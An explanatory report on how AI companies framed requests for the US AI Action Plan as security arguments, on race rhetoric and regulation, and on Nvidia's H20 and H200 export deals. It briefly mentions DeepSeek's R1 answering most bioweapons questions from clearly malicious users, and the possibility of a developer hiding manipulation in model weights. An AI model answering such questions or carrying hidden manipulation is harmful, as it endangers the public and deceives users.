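OpenAI's submission came from Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs. Anthropic (2025) had filed a week earlier, and Google's requests are in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Meta gave its submission to Platformer, which published *America crafts an AI action plan*, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarizes Amazon's. The last column of the table is an inference from each company's business.

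| Company | Main requests | Security reason | Commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Protection from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted works, bans on some Chinese technology | Chinese labs will overtake American ones that face limits they ignore | Lower legal costs and less competition |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls, government testing of powerful models, help with lab security | A rival state could build or steal powerful AI | Chinese competitors get fewer chips |
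| Meta | No export controls on open models | The world would build on DeepSeek instead | Meta can keep releasing Llama worldwide |
| Google | A single federal rulebook, freedom to train on copyrighted works, lighter chip rules | America's lead "is not assured" | Google can sell more cloud computing abroad |
| Amazon | Faster approval of power projects, more cloud computing in government | American leadership depends on energy and data centers | Amazon rents out data centers, including to government agencies |

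All five urged federal agencies to use more AI. They also gave security reasons for much narrower requests. Google wanted the patent office to keep reviewing patents it may have granted by mistake, and warned that foreign owners could use such patents to block American AI. It also asked for action against restrictive software licensing and called many of the government's older systems an "unacceptable national security risk". Google didn't name a company, but six months earlier it had complained to the European Commission about Microsoft's licensing terms.

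### OpenAI on copyright, state laws and Chinese models

OpenAI wanted AI training to count as fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted works regardless, so if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". News organizations, musicians and authors were suing OpenAI at the time (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and a favorable rule could have saved the company a lot of money.

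OpenAI's security argument supports access to data, but not necessarily free access. Paying for a book doesn't reduce what a lab can learn from it. Requiring payment could still slow American labs if owners refused to sell or if labs had to negotiate with millions of them, a difficulty Google raised. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and it remained one of the leading labs. But the judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, so the case doesn't show what would happen if labs had to license everything.

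OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year. It proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and receive protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Its example of such rules was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. Lehane argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which gives Chinese companies an advantage. This may be true, but SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI, which is also a security interest, and OpenAI's request would have put staying ahead of China before it.

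Lehane compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that Washington has long treated as a security risk. He wrote that Beijing could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data or manipulate its models to cause harm. The security requirements he suggested for friendly countries included a ban on Chinese equipment and models that violate privacy or create security risks. The worry about data applies only to DeepSeek's own app, but manipulation is also a concern when the weights run on an American server, because a user might not find a flaw that the developer had hidden in them. OpenAI did not claim to have found any such manipulation. A ban would also have removed a competitor that charged far less for a similar reasoning model.

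OpenAI also wanted faster security approval for companies that sell AI to federal agencies, a process it said took 12 to 18 months. The criteria it suggested included that a company be incorporated in the United States and have its own model ranked in the top 20 on a recognized test. OpenAI would easily meet both, but a start-up that had adapted someone else's open model might not.

### Opposite requests from the same rivalry

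Meta cited DeepSeek's R1 to warn that restricting American open models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard. Anthropic cited it to argue that the government needed to test powerful models quickly, reporting that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic also wanted export controls on some model weights. Open and closed developers later divided the same way in the dispute of July 2026.

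The companies also disagreed about chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. Google objected that it placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Anthropic thought parts of it were too loose. Buyers in second-tier countries could order up to 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would send some of them on to China. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and remove the caps on how many chips each could buy. It used a sales-planning term, "Total Addressable Market", to describe the countries not allied with China.

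Platformer noted that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before the company was well known. Ten months before DeepSeek released R1, Meta (2024) had told a Commerce Department agency that open source served national security. Meta had also lobbied against the ENFORCE Act because the act might block future releases, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI*. DeepSeek could have confirmed what Meta sincerely believed, or given it a more persuasive reason for an old request.

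A company's request is better evidence of sincere security concerns when it would burden the company itself. Anthropic wrote that developers like itself should have to test their systems if there is evidence of critical national security risks, whereas OpenAI wanted cooperation to be "purely voluntary". Mandatory testing would give Anthropic less freedom, though it would be less of a burden for a lab that already runs such tests. In September 2025 Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers, including Anthropic, to publish their safety plans.

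### What the government granted

The finished plan gave Meta much of what it wanted. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan strongly favored open models but left out copyright, despite the companies' requests. On exports, the plan aimed both to win foreign markets and to strengthen controls, as Davis Polk's *America’s AI Action Plan* explains, so companies on either side could find something to support. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* welcomed the sections on energy and testing but called again for strict export controls. By then the administration had said it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, as Google wanted and Anthropic did not.

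Companies had more difficulty with state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which opens by linking AI leadership to national security and "dominance across many domains". The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it could not cancel those laws itself. OpenAI had acknowledged in its submission that overriding them would take an act of Congress.

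### Race language and regulation

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Such talk could make countries feel insecure, discourage them from cooperating, and leave less time to discuss how to use AI well. It might also start a real race, in which developers cut corners on safety. They recommended describing AI as a shared opportunity instead.

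The Cold War provides an example of politicians talking about a race when there was not much of one. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead, but by then the supposed gap had helped to justify building more missiles.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, finds that industry representatives frequently appealed to hostility between countries. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how such appeals work against regulation. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief turns ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival, so anyone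 who proposes a rule seems to be helping the enemy. In his account, each government then removes safeguards because it fears the other will, and both become less safe.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. **A lead lasts.** He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.
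2. **Regulation slows companies down.** He replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD.
3. **Moving faster without safeguards makes a country more secure.** He replies that it makes disinformation easier to produce, spreads the ability to build biological weapons and, in the long run, could leave people unable to control AI.

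Abiri's reply to the third assumption is the most convincing. A terrorist who designs a pathogen with an American model threatens Americans even if the United States is years ahead of China. His reply to the first is weaker because a small lead can also be an argument for speed. In the 2013 race model, a leader with a competitor close behind has less room for caution. In addition, the gap he cites comes from a ranking of chatbots by which answers users prefer, which doesn't measure skill at hacking or weapons design.

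Whether the second assumption holds depends largely on the rule. Publishing a required safety plan may take a lab a few weeks of staff time, whereas a six-month pause could make it lose the lead. Car makers also had many years to adapt to environmental standards.

Abiri's evidence that both countries have given up safeguards is uneven. China dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI, but it kept security assessments and required companies to register their algorithms. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence on China is more circumstantial because its government deliberates in secret. He also quotes Anthropic as urging the US government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". In Anthropic's submission, the sentence continues "at the federal agencies", so it concerns the government's own adoption of AI, not safety rules for labs.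 Anthropic also raised the possibility of mandatory testing in the same submission.

### When an interested party is right

A security claim can be true even if a company profits from it. The rivalry between the United States and China is real. Abiri himself quotes Chinese leader Xi Jinping, who told officials in 2018 to seize the high ground in AI and called it a "strategic technology" in April 2025. AI also has military uses. The US military reportedly used Claude in the Iran war, and researchers linked to China's army have adapted Llama.

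Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it. A government that ignored every warning from people with a financial interest would lose much of its best information. If the rivalry is as dangerous as the companies claim, talking about it less would not make it safer, and if one country held back, the other might win.

Even if China is a serious military rival, that doesn't justify every policy AI companies request on security grounds. OpenAI, for example, may not need to train on books without paying for them in order to compete with China. Anthropic's request that intelligence agencies warn labs about foreign hackers is easier to defend, because it addresses the danger directly and would protect Anthropic's competitors too. Abiri's criticism is strongest where companies use a real rivalry to avoid arguing for a particular policy on its merits.

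### The H20 and the 15 percent deal

On most issues, a company can find a security argument that fits its commercial interest, and no other powerful company objects. Chip exports are an exception because Nvidia and Anthropic have opposing commercial interests, and each has a security argument for its side. Nvidia earns money by selling chips to China, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that use them.

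Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. It calculates at about 15 percent of the speed of the H100, then the usual chip for training large models, but it moves data from memory about 20 percent faster. That makes it good at running models, because much of the time needed to generate text is spent fetching data from memory. Anthropic told the White House that this also made the H20 useful for reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate a very large number of answers.

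In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and materials it could no longer use, but lowered the figure to $4.5 billion after finding other uses for some of the materials.

| Nvidia's quarter | What happened to H20 sales |
|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | $4.6 billion sold before the license rule, another $2.5 billion that Nvidia could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for unusable stock and purchase commitments |
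| May–July 2025 | No sales to China, and about $8 billion in lost revenue by Nvidia's estimate |
| August–October 2025 | About $50 million sold |

Nvidia therefore lost about $10.5 billion in revenue over the first two quarters. Adding the $4.5 billion charge would overstate the loss, because Nvidia would have had to pay for the chips to earn that revenue. For comparison, Nvidia's sales in China in its previous financial year were about $17 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue.

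In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licenses after all. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and that its competitor AMD had accepted the same terms for its own chip. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Winston & Strawn's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy* (2025) describes the payments as made in exchange for permission to export.

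Giving Washington 15 percent of the H20's price is hard to justify on security grounds. The payment wouldn't make the chip less dangerous if it would help China's military, and if the chip was harmless, there was no security reason to require a license. A government might accept a small risk in return for something valuable, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the licenses to a trade agreement on Chinese rare-earth magnets. But the control was imposed for a different reason. The deal also gave the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

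The legality of the 15 percent payment was also doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for a license application. By late August Nvidia had received some licenses, but the government had not published a rule requiring the payment. Even if Nvidia had owed 15 percent on all of the $50 million it sold in the following quarter, the government would have received only $7.5 million.

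Sales remained low largely because Beijing discouraged them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20 contained a "backdoor" through which outsiders could track or disable it. Nvidia denied that the chip had one. To prevent smuggling, members of the US Congress had recently proposed making exported chips report their location, which gave China a reason to distrust them.

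### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, but not its newer Blackwell chips, to approved customers in China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 calculates about 6.7 times as fast as the H20. On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China, and prosecutors stressed the military importance of such chips.

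The Commerce Department published its conditions for the sales to China in January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The number shipped to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and exporters must show that the sales won't cause a shortage at home. The government could avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes by collecting its 25 percent as an import tariff, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and enter the United States for testing before they go to China.

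US permission to export chips to China did not quickly lead to sales. In February 2026 Nvidia said the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and didn't know whether China would let them in. In August Nvidia still assumed no data center revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. A company would normally include large, reliable orders in its forecast, though leaving them out doesn't show that no chips arrived.

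### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the United States is more secure when Chinese developers use American chips. Programmers who learn Nvidia's software have a reason to keep buying its hardware. If they can't buy it, he says, they will help Huawei improve its own chips and software, which Huawei can sell around the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the same reasoning in July 2025, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

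Anthropic argues that exported chips would help a rival build powerful AI. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) called America's lead in computing power essential to national security and prosperity. In January 2026, Dario Amodei compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Nvidia would gain billions of dollars in sales from exports to China and hold back a future competitor. If exports were restricted, Anthropic would face weaker Chinese labs and perhaps less competition for scarce chips. Microsoft, another large buyer of Nvidia's chips, supported a 2025 bill that would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, while Nvidia opposed it. But Amodei's position carried some commercial risk. Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic two months before his remark, so he was publicly attacking the policy of an investor and supplier.

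Much of the disagreement depends on how many chips China can make. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese labs want a million chips a year and Chinese factories can make 400,000. If Nvidia sells the labs 300,000, they have 700,000 instead of 400,000, and Chinese chipmakers still sell everything they produce. Nvidia's sales would mostly add to China's computing power. But if Chinese factories could make the full million, Nvidia's chips would replace Chinese ones and take money from Huawei.

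Liang Wenfeng's complaints about DeepSeek's chip shortage suggest that China is closer to the first case for now. Nvidia can reply that the effect on Huawei will matter more in the long run, because chipmakers improve by selling chips and working with customers. This is less persuasive because China's government discourages labs from buying Nvidia's chips even when they are available, so Huawei can count on many Chinese customers whatever Washington decides.
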